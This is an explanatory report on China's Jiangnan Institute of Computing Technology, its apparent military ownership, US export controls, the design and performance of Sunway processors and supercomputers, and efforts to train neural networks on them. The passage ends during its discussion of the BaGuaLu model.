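# The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, Sunway chips and US export controls

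## What the Jiangnan Institute is and who else builds Sunway computers

The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology (江南计算技术研究所) is a Chinese research institute that works on supercomputers and their processors. It is in Wuxi, a city in Jiangsu province about two hours' drive west of Shanghai, and is also called Jiangnan Computing Lab or JICT in English. It is unrelated to Jiangnan University, a civilian university in the same city. Some writers credit the institute alone with developing Sunway (also written ShenWei), a family of Chinese processors and the supercomputers that use them, while others also credit partners. The best known of these machines, Sunway TaihuLight, topped the public world ranking of supercomputers from June 2016 to June 2018.

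In June 2019 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, added the institute to its Entity List of foreign organizations that may receive controlled American goods, software and technology only under license. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) describes three organizations as leading China's push towards the next generation of supercomputers: the institute, the computer maker Sugon, and the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT). Officials cited Sugon's publicly acknowledged military customers and NUDT's use of American chips in machines that they believed ran simulations of nuclear explosions. For the institute, they cited only its owner, a research institute of the army's General Staff, and its purpose: "Its mission is to support China's military modernization." The published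 case against the institute therefore rests almost entirely on its institutional connection to the army, and the evidence for that connection is less complete than the official wording suggests.

Engineers rate supercomputers in flops (floating-point operations per second), the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers a machine performs each second. A petaflops is 10^15 flops and an exaflops is 10^18. A flops figure means little unless the precision of the numbers is also given. Scientific simulations usually store each number in 64 bits (double precision), because rounding errors accumulate over a long run. AI training tolerates less precise numbers, commonly of 16 bits (half precision). In *Research on homegrown manycore architecture for intelligent computing* (2019), Li, Zheng and colleagues at the institute describe the core of AI computation as low-precision linear algebra.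 Many chips run far faster in half precision than in double, so comparing a half-precision figure with a double-precision one is misleading.

The standard test is Linpack, in which the computer solves a large, dense system of linear equations, Ax = b, in double precision. Its score is the speed it sustains, which is lower than its theoretical peak. TaihuLight scored 93 petaflops against a peak of 125, or 74 percent, according to *International HPC Activities*, slides from September 2016 by Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee. Dongarra co-founded the TOP500, which ranks supercomputers by Linpack score every June and November. CIO's *China builds world's fastest supercomputer without U.S. chips* pointed out in 2016 that the ranking includes none of the machines that American intelligence agencies use. There is little reason to expect Chinese agencies to disclose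 more.

### The 56th Research Institute

Little about the institute's early history is certain. Online encyclopedias say it was founded in 1951, but that date needs a better source. China had no electronic computer of its own until the late 1950s, so if the date is right, the institute must have begun with other work.

In *Countering Chinese Cyber Operations*, Stokes and Hsiao (2012) compared the Third Department of the General Staff, the signals intelligence service of the People's Liberation Army, to the US National Security Agency. They counted 12 operational bureaus, a computing center and three research institutes in the department. They judged the computing center, in Beijing, to be the likely hub of the department's cyber operations, with code-breaking among its probable tasks. NUDT in Changsha and the "Third Department 56th Research Institute in Wuxi" supported the center with basic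 and developmental research on high-performance computing. Stokes and Hsiao note that cracking advanced encryption takes supercomputing, which explains why such a service would be interested in fast computers.

Stokes had been a signals intelligence officer in the US Air Force, and the study is detailed about units, commanders and places, but it is still outside analysis. He and Hsiao called their view of the department's leading role in cyber surveillance an "informed hypothesis", formed without officially verified evidence. The passage on Wuxi includes the 56th's city and field of work but no civilian name.

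BIS supplied the name seven years later, when it wrote in one sentence of a legal notice that the 56th owns the Jiangnan Institute. BIS gave no evidence. The sentence also places the 56th under the General Staff, which China had broken up three years earlier, so the drafter was probably working from older material. The claim carries weight because several departments, including Defense, sit on the committee that decides on listings and may have seen intelligence that they did not publish, but outsiders cannot check the claim.

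Other writers treat the two as a single body. *国产超算260核处理器背后的DEC公司* ("The DEC company behind the domestic supercomputer's 260-core processor"), a post on a Chinese robotics forum from around the time of TaihuLight's debut, puts "56所", the 56th institute, in brackets after the Jiangnan name. A forum post is poor evidence for anything about the Chinese military, but this one is about an American computer company and uses the number in passing, as a nickname that needs no explaining.

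Stokes and Hsiao describe a similar case in the same department. The Beijing computing center was also the 418th Research Institute, had the military cover designation Unit 61539, and may have used the name Beijing North Commercial College. The Jiangnan name also looks like a public name for an organization that the army identifies by number, and "owned by" may be an American drafter's description of a relationship that is not really ownership. That reading seems likelier, but it is inferred from a pattern, and a single official Chinese document could overturn it.

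If the institute is the 56th Research Institute, then a unit of army intelligence has been publishing papers on processor design in Chinese journals. If the 56th merely owns it, the institute could have its own staff and civilian work. American officials would have had grounds to list it in either case, but the difference has a practical consequence for exporters. The 2019 entry gives two aliases for the institute and two addresses on Shanshui East Road in Wuxi, but "56th Research Institute" is not among the aliases. BIS therefore left out of the entry either another name for the institute, which appears in its own notice, or the institute's parent.

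The 56th's current place in the military is also less certain than references to China's "Cyberspace Force" suggest, because the documented changes concern only its parent department. China created the Strategic Support Force in the reorganization of 2015–16, and the encyclopedia article *People's Liberation Army Strategic Support Force* says that the force's Network Systems Department took in cyber units from the old Third Department. China dissolved the force in April 2024. Its network arm became the Cyberspace Force, and its space arm became the Aerospace Force.

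Stokes (2016), in *Prepared Statement of Mark A. Stokes*, testified to a US congressional commission in the middle of the first reshuffle. He said only that the reforms had likely affected the signals intelligence organization, but that the basic missions of its bureaus and offices had probably survived. It is reasonable to infer from the institute's work that the 56th moved with the cyber units, first into the Network Systems Department and then into the Cyberspace Force, but this is not certain, because some of the General Staff's research institutes went to the space arm.

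### The partner organizations

The official credit for TaihuLight does not mention the institute. TOP500 (2016) named the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology (NRCPC) as the developer. Dongarra's slides list NRCPC as the system vendor, the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center as the processor vendor, and the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi as the host. A fourth partner, Sunway Microelectronics, is in Chengdu.

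NRCPC puts the whole machine together, as it did for TaihuLight's predecessor, Sunway BlueLight, which went into service in the city of Jinan in 2011. Sources disagree about where NRCPC is. The South China Morning Post's *China's blacklisted supercomputer organisations* places it in Jiangsu, the province that contains Wuxi, but *一种面向高性能计算的自主众核处理器结构* ("A homegrown many-core processor architecture for high-performance computing"; Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2015) gives a Beijing address for NRCPC's own engineers. It may well have offices in both. NRCPC also trains people, including two of the paper's five authors, who took their master's degrees there.

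The Shanghai center designs processors. It was founded in 2003, is located in the city's Zhangjiang High-Tech Park and, according to the South China Morning Post, reports to Shanghai's science and technology committee, a civilian body. The newspaper also says that Sunway Microelectronics supplies chips for TaihuLight and that the Shanghai center developed them. The names are easy to confuse. BIS lists "Shenwei Micro" as an alias of the Shanghai center and "Chengdu Shenwei Technology" as an alias of Sunway Microelectronics, and the processors themselves are also called "Shenwei".

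The supercomputing center in Wuxi houses TaihuLight and gives outside researchers time on it. Dongarra describes the center as a joint effort of Tsinghua University, the city and the province. China's Ministry of Science and Technology (2016) states that Tsinghua runs the machine. The ministry's examples of its use are all civilian. For instance, pharmacologists at the Shanghai Institute of Materia Medica used it to finish in two weeks computations that would otherwise have taken ten months. The university-run center is separate from the Jiangnan Institute, which the army owns, but both are in the same district of Wuxi, at different addresses, so "the supercomputer lab in Wuxi" could refer to either.

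The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) lists the Shanghai center, Sunway Microelectronics and the Wuxi center in separate entries, each with its own aliases and addresses. It came almost two years after the rule that listed the institute. NRCPC, the developer of record, appears in neither rule.

### Who designed the SW26010

TaihuLight's processor, the SW26010, is where these roles become hard to separate, because published accounts credit three different organizations with it.

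| Credited with the SW26010 | By whom |
|---|---|
| Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center | Dongarra; South China Morning Post |
| NRCPC | Michael Feldman, for TOP500's news service |
| Jiangnan Institute | CIO; the Chinese forum post |

Counting how many sources credit each organization does not help much, because the sources are not independent. Dongarra's technical report of June 2016 states that the Shanghai center "designed" the processor, in a passage quoted in insideHPC's *China Leads TOP500 with Home-grown Technology* (2016). Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, acknowledges drawing much of his information from the same report, but he credits NRCPC with developing the chip and the Shanghai center with manufacturing it, which would be unusual for a design center. CIO's reporter, covering the same announcement, credited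 the "Jiangnan Computing Research Lab in Wuxi" without giving a source.

Papers by Chinese engineers are better evidence. In the 2015 paper, which they submitted in October 2014, Zheng and colleagues present a processor with four core groups, each with one managing core and 64 computing cores in an eight-by-eight grid. The SW26010 has the same layout, though they do not name it. They report a peak of just over one teraflops (a thousandth of a petaflops) for their prototype, while the chip in TaihuLight reaches about three, so they were probably describing an earlier version of it.

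The paper's five authors call the architecture their own team's work over many years. Three belonged to the State Key Laboratory of Mathematical Engineering and Advanced Computing in Wuxi and two to NRCPC. None gave a Shanghai affiliation or the Jiangnan Institute's name.

The institute's name appears four years later in the 2019 paper on processors for AI, whose nine authors all give the Jiangnan Institute as their affiliation. The lead author is Li Hongliang, one of the three Wuxi authors. The biographical notes in the two papers agree on his year of birth and his doctorate from NUDT, so this is the same man. The second author is a Zheng Fang, very probably the lead author of the 2015 paper. Li and colleagues discuss the Sunway processor in TaihuLight in much the same terms as the earlier paper, including the deep fusion of two kinds of core on one chip. Either the designers changed employers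 between the two papers or the state laboratory and the institute share staff. In both cases, people at the institute are connected to the architecture.

A third paper, *Shenwei-26010* (Hu, Ke and colleagues, 2021), complicates this. It describes the finished chip, and none of its seven authors appears on either of the other two papers. It also focuses on different problems, the ones engineers face when turning an architecture into something a factory can make. These include running all 260 cores stably at 1.5 gigahertz, holding down power, and getting an acceptable yield of working chips from a piece of silicon larger than 500 square millimeters.

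The most likely explanation is that "designed" covers two jobs. People in Wuxi, working with NRCPC, devised the architecture, which includes the kinds of core, how they are grouped and how they exchange data. The Shanghai center then engineered the physical chip, and Hu's team may well be its staff. Dongarra's slides fit this reading. He names Shanghai as the processor's vendor, but when he lists China's three separate lines of supercomputer development, he labels this one "Jiangnan (Shenwei)", which suggests that the institute was behind the whole program. The funding also fits, since Dongarra, like Zheng and colleagues, cites the national program for advanced chips as a funder of the work.

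None of this proves that the work was divided that way, and a direct statement from any of the three organizations would be stronger evidence than all of it. If it was, the United States listed the architects in June 2019 but did not list the engineers who turned their plans into chips until April 2021.

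## Sunway processors and the supercomputers built from them

The Jiangnan Institute was developing ShenWei processors by 2006, when the S-1 appeared, according to insideHPC. The third generation, a 16-core chip named the SW1600, went into Sunway BlueLight in 2011. The SW26010 in TaihuLight is the fourth, and an enlarged version, the SW26010-Pro, powers TaihuLight's successor. Peak chip speed rose about a hundredfold between the SW1600 and the SW26010-Pro, from 141 gigaflops (billions of operations per second) to 13.8 teraflops.

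BlueLight ranked 14th in the world in 2011, and Feldman puts its speed at 796 teraflops. The SW1600's 16 cores ran at 1.1 GHz, so its 141 gigaflops work out to eight operations per core per cycle (16 × 8 × 1.1). The SW26010's computing cores also perform eight.

### Descent from the DEC Alpha

The Alpha was a processor family that the American company Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold in the 1990s. The case that the Sunway SW1600 is related to it comes from the technology writer Nebojsa Novakovic, whose findings appear in insideHPC's *Chinese Sunway Bluelight Super is DEC Alpha, One Decade Removed* (2011). He thought each SW1600 core looked much like an improved Alpha 21164A with an added vector unit, which applies one instruction to several numbers at once.

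Dongarra, relying on what the center told him, said the SW26010 is not an Alpha variant. The Next Platform's *A Look Inside China’s Chart-Topping New Supercomputer*, from June 2016, reports his statement but also a "strong resemblance" to the Alpha. Hu and colleagues, who engineered the finished chip, likewise call its instruction set an original design.

These claims conflict less than they seem to. An instruction set is the list of commands that a processor accepts, and the core is the circuitry that carries them out. Engineers can keep one and replace the other. Novakovic was comparing the cores of the older chip, while Hu and colleagues were describing the instruction set of the newer one, and they also write that they based the SW26010 on the SW1600. Most likely, the early Sunway cores started from the Alpha and the designers then moved away from it. The denials don't rule this out,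 because they come from people with an interest in the design being seen as original, or from Dongarra relaying their answers.

This matters little in any case, because the 21164A was a single-core chip from the mid-1990s and had no equivalent of the grid of small cores that made the SW26010 fast.

### Inside the SW26010

Many supercomputers pair an ordinary processor with separate accelerator chips that do most of the arithmetic. The SW26010 combines the two on one chip. The chip has four core groups, each with its own connection to 8 GB of main memory (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2016, *The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer*). Each group has a managing core, which is a complete processor core that can run an operating system. The group's 64 computing cores can run only users' programs and cannot handle interrupts (signals that make a processor drop its current task for a more urgent one). The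 designers kept these cores simple to fit as much arithmetic capacity as possible on the chip.

The computing cores also lack ordinary data caches, which are small, fast memories that the hardware fills automatically with recently used data. Each core instead has 64 KB of "scratchpad" memory, and the programmer has to write code that copies a block of data in from main memory, works on it, and copies the result out. Software can make the scratchpad imitate a cache, but Fu and colleagues found this slow and recommend managing it by hand in most cases.

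This makes the chip hard to program. Dongarra reports that existing software usually runs without changes, but only on the managing cores, which supply about 3 percent of the chip's speed. To use the other cores, programmers have to restructure their code. Ten people turned 20,000 lines of one widely used atmospheric model into 100,000. The supercomputing center in Wuxi had 20 staff to help users with such work.

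The peak speed follows from a short calculation. A computing core works on 256 bits at a time, which is four double-precision numbers, and a multiplication and an addition on each make eight operations per cycle. At 1.45 GHz that is 11.6 gigaflops. A managing core has two such pipelines and reaches 23.2, according to the computational scientist Karl Rupp. So:

- 256 computing cores × 11.6 gigaflops = 2,970 gigaflops
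- 4 managing cores × 23.2 gigaflops = 93 gigaflops
- one chip = about 3.06 teraflops
- 40,960 chips × 3.06 teraflops = about 125 petaflops

Hu and colleagues give 3.168 teraflops for the same chip. They assume a clock of 1.5 GHz, and the same calculation at that speed gives exactly their figure.

The chip's weak point is the speed of its main memory. Each second it can perform 3,060 billion operations but fetch only 136.5 GB of data, so to stay busy it has to perform 22.4 operations on every byte, or about 180 on every eight-byte double-precision number. Dongarra calculated about 7 operations per byte for Knights Landing, Intel's comparable chip of the time.

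### TaihuLight's results

Linpack hides this weakness because most of the test consists of multiplying dense blocks of numbers. The larger the blocks, the more often the chip reuses each number it has fetched. Multiplying two blocks with n rows and n columns takes 2n³ operations, while the two inputs and the result occupy 24n² bytes, so the chip performs n/12 operations per byte. To reach 22.4 operations per byte, n has to be about 270. Three blocks of that size need 1.7 MB, which is far more than one core's 64 KB but well within the 4 MB that the 64 scratchpads of a core group hold together. The cores can pool their scratchpads because the grid lets them pass data directly to one another. This is how the chip could sustain 74 percent of its peak despite its slow memory.

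TaihuLight scored almost three times as high on Linpack as the previous leader, NUDT's Tianhe-2, and used less power (15.4 megawatts against 17.8). Dongarra (2016) pointed out in *Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer makes its appearance* that the next six machines on the list combined were barely faster than TaihuLight.

TaihuLight did much worse on a second test, High-Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG). The computer again solves a system of linear equations, but a sparse one, in which nearly all the coefficients are zero, as they are in many physical simulations. It improves an approximate answer step by step, and at each step it has to fetch the whole matrix again but does very little arithmetic with each entry. In the June 2016 ranking by the HPCG project (2016), TaihuLight reached 0.37 petaflops, or 0.3 percent of its peak. Tianhe-2 reached 1.1 percent of its peak and Japan's K computer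 4.9 percent. Both were also faster than TaihuLight in absolute terms, although the K computer's peak speed was less than a tenth of TaihuLight's.

By a rough estimate, memory bandwidth alone limits TaihuLight to about 0.7 percent of its peak speed on sparse-matrix calculations. For each nonzero entry, a program typically fetches an 8-byte value and a 4-byte index of its position, then does one multiplication and one addition. That is one operation for every six bytes, but the chip must do 22.4 operations per byte to reach its peak speed. TaihuLight's total memory bandwidth is about 5,590 terabytes per second, so a program could run at no more than about 0.93 petaflops. The machine achieved about 40 percent of that. Dongarra also blamed its modest network, which may account for part of the remaining loss.

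Which of the two tests is fairer depends on the program. Despite TaihuLight's low HPCG score, Dongarra thought it was more than a "stunt" machine, the critics' term for earlier Chinese leaders that they considered good for Linpack and little else. His reason was that three of the six finalists for that year's Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for supercomputer applications, had run on it. Two of the three sustained 30 to 40 petaflops, according to Feldman. Lockwood (2016), in *An uninformed perspective on TaihuLight's design*, called the system a notable achievement but warned that outsiders did not know how mature its software was. TaihuLight was therefore useful for science, but suited to problems that reuse their data heavily and to teams able to rewrite their code.

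TaihuLight's processors were Chinese, but the parts connecting them may not have been. Feldman called the network homegrown. Dongarra told The Next Platform that it looked like InfiniBand, a standard Western technology, and could have come from Mellanox, the Israeli company that led the InfiniBand market. Lockwood treated it as InfiniBand.

### The new-generation Sunway system

The developers never formally unveiled TaihuLight's successor, often called OceanLight or OceanLite, so nearly everything known about it comes from research papers. In *Sunway supercomputer architecture towards exascale computing* (2021), Gao, Zheng and colleagues set out a design whose processor, network chips and software were all domestic. The Next Platform summarized their plan in February 2021 as more than 80,000 chips of over 12 teraflops each. The researchers expected about 700 petaflops on Linpack.

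The machine that followed is larger. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a program run on 107,520 SW26010-Pro chips, with almost 42 million cores in total. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (Guo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) puts the system at 102,400 chips. If each cabinet holds 1,024 chips, as in TaihuLight, these figures equal 105 and 100 full cabinets. The later count may leave out spares, or five cabinets may have been removed or reassigned.

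The chip keeps the layout of the SW26010 and enlarges almost every part of it.

| | SW26010 | SW26010-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Core groups | 4 | 6 |
| Cores | 260 | 390 |
| Clock | 1.45 GHz | 2.25 GHz |
| Operations per cycle, per computing core | 8 | 16 |
| Local memory per computing core | 64 KB | 256 KB |
| Peak, double precision | 3.06 teraflops | 13.8 teraflops |
| Main memory | 32 GB | 96 GB |
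| Memory bandwidth | 136.5 GB/s | 307.2 GB/s |
| Operations needed per byte fetched | 22.4 | 45 |

The new chip's peak can be calculated the same way. Its 384 computing cores, at 16 operations per cycle and 2.25 GHz, give 13,824 gigaflops, which matches the figure Guo and colleagues report. Lockwood's *New Sunway* also records a figure of 14.03 teraflops, which probably includes the six managing cores. The whole machine peaks at 1.42 exaflops with 102,400 chips and 1.49 exaflops with 107,520.

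Chip speed rose by a factor of 4.5 from one generation to the next but memory bandwidth by only 2.25, so the imbalance doubled. To run at full speed, a program now has to perform 45 operations on every byte it loads from memory, or 360 on every double-precision number. Liu and colleagues themselves call the memory "relatively modest". For dense algebra, the larger local memory makes up for this. Doubling the operations per byte requires blocks with sides twice as long, which take up four times the space, and the designers quadrupled the local memory. The larger local memory does not make up for the imbalance in sparse problems. Gao and colleagues expected a little over 3 petaflops on HPCG from a machine with a peak of one exaflops, which is again 0.3 percent of peak.

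Applications on the finished machine follow the same pattern. Google had claimed that its Sycamore quantum processor took 200 seconds to do a random-circuit task that would take a conventional supercomputer 10,000 years. Liu and colleagues simulated the same circuit in 304 seconds. Their simulation of a larger random circuit sustained 1.2 exaflops in single precision (32-bit numbers), about 80 percent of the machine's peak, which is no higher in single than in double precision. The work won a Gordon Bell Prize, but they had chosen a method that keeps the ratio of operations to bytes high.

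Guo and colleagues simulated burning rocket fuel, a mixed workload, and reached 32 percent of peak performance in single precision. They also ran the program on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with much faster memory relative to its arithmetic. Fugaku did best on the part that solves sparse equations, which they attribute to its memory bandwidth.

The machine's location is uncertain. Sunway's developers completed a prototype in Jinan in 2018, and TOP500's *Prototypes of China's exascale supercomputers point to some new realities* names Jinan as the planned site of the full system. A marine science laboratory in Qingdao, another city in Shandong province, helped develop that prototype, and Morgan (2026), in *A Deep Dive On China’s “LineShine” All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer*, places the finished machine in Qingdao. Lockwood writes only "maybe" Qingdao. The quantum circuit paper has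 14 authors, 12 of them affiliated with the Wuxi center, so people in Wuxi use the system, but the hardware is probably not there.

### Why the machine is not on the TOP500

The best public estimate of the machine's Linpack speed comes from David Kahaner, founder of the Asian Technology Information Program, who spoke at a supercomputing conference in November 2021. DatacenterDynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers* reports his figures as 1.05 exaflops sustained and about 1.3 at peak. That peak is lower than the chip counts imply, so the test may have covered only part of the machine. Morgan also reports a rumor that the machine was running by March 2021, more than a year before the American system Frontier went into production. If that is right, a Sunway machine was probably the first to reach an exaflops in double precision. Its operators never submitted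 a score, so the claim is unofficial.

Accounts differ on when China stopped submitting systems to the Top500 list. insideHPC's *Trying to read China's new top 100 supercomputing list* (2025) dates the halt to 2017. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) says China returned after three years, which would put the halt in 2023. DatacenterDynamics, drawing on the trade publication HPCwire, reports that in 2019 China provisionally entered two systems of about 260 and 315 petaflops, then withdrew them before publication. Either would have taken first place from the American machine Summit, at 149 petaflops. If that happened, 2017 is too early. insideHPC may have confused the halt with China's loss of first place, since 2017 was the last year in which a Chinese machine led the November list. China's retreat from the list seems to have begun in 2019 with its largest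 machines.

The usual explanation is fear of sanctions. Dongarra has speculated that holding first place might "cause the US to take actions against China", Ling reports in *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*. insideHPC calls this the consensus theory and notes that China's own top-100 list also omits the exascale machines. The timing fits, because 2019 was also the year the United States listed the institute, but no Chinese official has publicly confirmed the motive.

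Chinese researchers published the number of chips, the layout of the processor and the speed of their programs, so the machines were not secret in the ordinary sense. One of their papers won the field's main prize. The Next Platform observed in late 2021 that China also made sure word of the machines got out in other ways. An American official could learn nearly everything of importance from the open literature. China gave up the headlines, which makes sense if it worried more about American politics than American intelligence. This did not protect it very well. The United States listed three more Sunway organizations in April 2021, within weeks of the machine's rumored start.

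### LineShine

China returned to the top of the TOP500 list in June 2026 with LineShine, a supercomputer at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen that does not use Sunway technology. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists it at 2.198 exaflops on Linpack, ahead of the American El Capitan at 1.809. Its chief designer is Lu Yutong of Sun Yat-sen University, according to the university's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026). Morgan reports that the Shenzhen center designed the processor, the LX2, with Huawei, and that its cores use the instruction set of the British company Arm.

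The LX2 has 304 cores, so LineShine, with 13,789,440 cores, has 45,360 chips. Its peak of 2.74 exaflops comes to about 60 teraflops per chip, more than four times that of the SW26010-Pro. Like the Sunway machines, LineShine has no separate accelerators, but its designers did more to improve memory. Guo and colleagues, who also tested a small pilot system with LX2 chips, describe a layer of fast memory inside the processor package, which eases the shortage of bandwidth but makes more work for programmers. LineShine also leads the HPCG ranking, with 22.0 petaflops. That is only 0.8 percent of its peak, but El Capitan reaches 0.6 percent, so a low percentage on this test no longer distinguishes Chinese machines.

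The Shenzhen center's exascale machine also arrived late. Kahaner said in 2021 that the center had planned a two-exaflops system for 2022 around a Chinese version of an AMD processor, and that it would probably be delayed after the United States listed AMD's Chinese partner. LineShine, which is about as fast as the planned system but uses a different chip, arrived four years after the planned date.

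It is unclear why China submitted this machine after holding back the others. Experts who spoke to Reuters thought China wanted to demonstrate self-sufficiency. That is plausible, but submitting the new-generation Sunway system, which also had a domestic processor, would have done the same in 2021. Either the government now worries less about provoking Washington, or it expects further restrictions to do less damage.

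LineShine kept first place on the November 2026 TOP500 list, and the top ten did not change. China has 18 systems on that list and the United States has 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Ten years earlier, China had about a third of the 500 systems. According to TOP500 (2026), no other big Chinese system was reported, so no new machine in Wuxi officially debuted. TaihuLight's 93 petaflops, from 2016, is still the highest Linpack score publicly reported for a Sunway machine.

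## Training neural networks on Sunway machines

Reports about AI on Sunway computers tend to conflate three claims: that a machine can run AI software, that it can hold a very large model, and that it can train a useful one. The published evidence that Sunway machines can run the software is solid, and the evidence that they can hold very large models is fairly good. There is almost no published evidence that they can train a useful large model.

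A neural network is a chain of calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a program runs examples through the network, measures the error, and calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect that error (the gradient). It then adjusts every parameter slightly and repeats the process with new examples. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication or convolution, in which a small grid of parameters slides across an image. Both operations can use the same data many times, which suits the SW26010.

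### Neural networks on TaihuLight

Chinese researchers were running neural networks on TaihuLight by 2017. swDNN, a library from that year, provides routines for the layers that need the most computation. swCaffe includes swDNN and is an adaptation of Caffe, a program then popular for training image-recognition networks.

The main difficulty was fitting the work into 64 KB of local memory per core. *swCaffe* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2019) divides each matrix into an eight-by-eight grid of blocks and gives every core in a core group one block from each matrix. In each of the multiplication's eight steps, one core per row broadcasts its block of the first matrix along the row, and one core per column broadcasts its block of the second matrix down the column. Every core multiplies the two blocks it now has and adds the product to its share of the answer, so the cores need to load each number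 from main memory only once. Li and colleagues at the Jiangnan Institute explain that swDNN also reserves twice the local memory each piece of data needs, so that the next piece can arrive while the cores work on the current one.

The SW26010 was at a disadvantage because it is no faster in single precision, which Caffe normally uses, than in double. The Nvidia K40m, a graphics processor (GPU) from 2013, peaks at 4.29 teraflops in single precision and 1.43 in double. The SW26010 had about twice the K40m's peak speed in double precision but only 70 percent of it in single.

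Fang and colleagues measured how many images per second each processor could get through in training:

| Network | SW26010 | Nvidia K40m | 12-core Intel processor | SW26010 relative to K40m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.2 | 79.3 | 12.0 | 119% |
| VGG-16 | 6.2 | 13.8 | 1.1 | 45% |
| VGG-19 | 5.5 | 11.2 | 1.1 | 49% |
| GoogLeNet | 15.0 | 66.1 | 4.9 | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 5.6 | 25.5 | 2.0 | 22% |

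The Sunway chip beat the GPU only on AlexNet, in large part because the GPU spent more than 40 percent of its time copying data from the host computer. The Sunway chip performs poorly on ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet because their layers are narrow. As on Linpack, it needs large matrices to keep its cores busy, and Fang and colleagues put the minimum in single precision at about 160 rows and columns. Narrow layers produce smaller matrices, which leave the cores idle while they wait for data from memory.

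The institute's engineers report better results. Li and colleagues write that swDNN ran convolutions two to nine times as fast as Nvidia's K40m. That figure may be accurate but misleading, because it covers one operation and leaves out the layers that mostly move data, which also add to training time. The K40m was also four years old by 2017, when Nvidia released the V100, which has special circuits for AI.

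swCaffe trains on many chips at once by giving each its own share of the images. Each chip computes a gradient from its share, then the chips exchange and average their gradients and all make the same adjustment to the model. TaihuLight groups its chips in blocks of 256, and the links between blocks have about a quarter of the bandwidth of those inside, which complicates the averaging. Fang and colleagues renumbered the chips so that the biggest exchanges were within a block. By their formula, this cuts traffic on the slow links by a factor of 256 when 1,024 chips are used.

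On 1,024 chips, a fortieth of the machine, ResNet-50 trained up to 928 times as fast as on one. The scaling is excellent, but training on a single chip was slow. Together, the chips processed about 5,160 images per second, which about 200 K40m GPUs would match if they scaled perfectly.

The rest of the machine would have been hard to use in this way. In the best result, each chip handled 32 images per step. At that rate, 1,024 chips reach about 32,000 images per step, the most with which researchers then knew how to train ResNet-50 accurately. All 40,960 chips would have needed 1.3 million images per step, roughly the whole training set of ImageNet, the collection of pictures used in these tests.

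Fang and colleagues report speeds but not the accuracy of the trained networks. Li and colleagues mention larger jobs, including a Go program that learned from 240 million samples on 256 chips, but do not say how well it played.

### What the institute's engineers wanted

In a 2019 paper, the institute's engineers noted that the computation AI demanded had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2017, and that the V100's peak speed for AI was about 17 times its double-precision peak. The SW26010 offered no such gain. For future chips, they wanted accelerator cores customized for the main AI algorithms and better ways to share data on the chip, so that programs would depend less on main memory. They also wanted a design that could adapt as the algorithms changed and remain programmable.

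*Bridging the Gap between Deep Learning and Frustrated Quantum Spin System* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes two improvements in how the SW26010-Pro's cores handle data. Cores can exchange data without being in the same row or column, and they can use part of their local memory as a cache. The chip also reaches 55.3 teraflops in half precision, four times its speed in double precision.

The processor does not seem to include the special AI cores, though. Each computing core handles 512 bits at a time, according to *TensorMD* (2023), which describes a program that simulates atoms with machine-learned forces. That is 32 half-precision numbers, or 64 operations per cycle if the core multiplies and adds. At 2.25 GHz, 384 cores then reach 55,296 gigaflops, exactly the peak that Guo and colleagues give. Ordinary vector instructions therefore account for the whole peak, without dedicated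 matrix circuits. LineShine's processors do have such circuits, as Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026) reports.

### BaGuaLu and the 174 trillion parameters

The best-known AI result from a Sunway machine is BaGuaLu, training software for the new-generation system that a group led from Tsinghua University presented at the PPoPP conference in 2022. The group reported a speed of more than one exaflops in mixed precision (mostly half, with some steps in single) when training a model with 14.5 trillion parameters. It also reported that the software could train a model with 174 trillion parameters, the figure news reports cited more often.

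Both are mixture-of-experts models. In a dense network, every input passes through every parameter. In a mixture of experts, some layers contain many alternative sets of parameters, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token (a word or part of one) to only one or a few of them. The amount of arithmetic depends on the parameters each token uses, but memory has to hold all of them. Designers can therefore add experts, and trillions of parameters, with little extra arithmetic per token. However, this requires more communication, because the experts sit on different nodes and the tokens have to travel to them.

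Whether 174 trillion parameters fit is a matter of simple arithmetic. A common method of mixed-precision training needs 16 bytes per parameter:

- 2 bytes for the parameter in half precision
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more exact copy of the parameter
- 8 bytes for two running averages that guide the adjustments

At that rate, a model with 174 trillion parameters needs 2,784 terabytes. BaGuaLu ran on 96,000 nodes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer*. With 96 GB each, those nodes have 9,216 terabytes of memory in total. The model would take up 30 percent of it, or 29 GB per node, and leave the rest for intermediate results and communication. The claim that the machine can hold such a model is therefore credible.

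The "brain-scale" label is based on comparing a model's parameter count with the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, in a human brain. A parameter is one number in a multiplication, without the chemistry and timing of a living synapse. The count is a poor guide even for comparing artificial networks, since it leaves out how many parameters each token uses, how much data the model learned from and how well it performs. In 2021, for example, engineers pretrained a 10-trillion-parameter model in ten days on just 512 GPUs.

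### Whether anyone finished training one

The sources disagree about how far work on the largest model got. Members of the BaGuaLu group write in the Chinese abstract of *Challenges and Measures for Efficient Training of Trillion-Parameter Pre-Trained Models* (Ma, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) that they "trained" a model with 174 trillion parameters. The English abstract says only that such a model "is proposed". Tom's Hardware described a finished model with possible uses from self-driving cars to scientific research.

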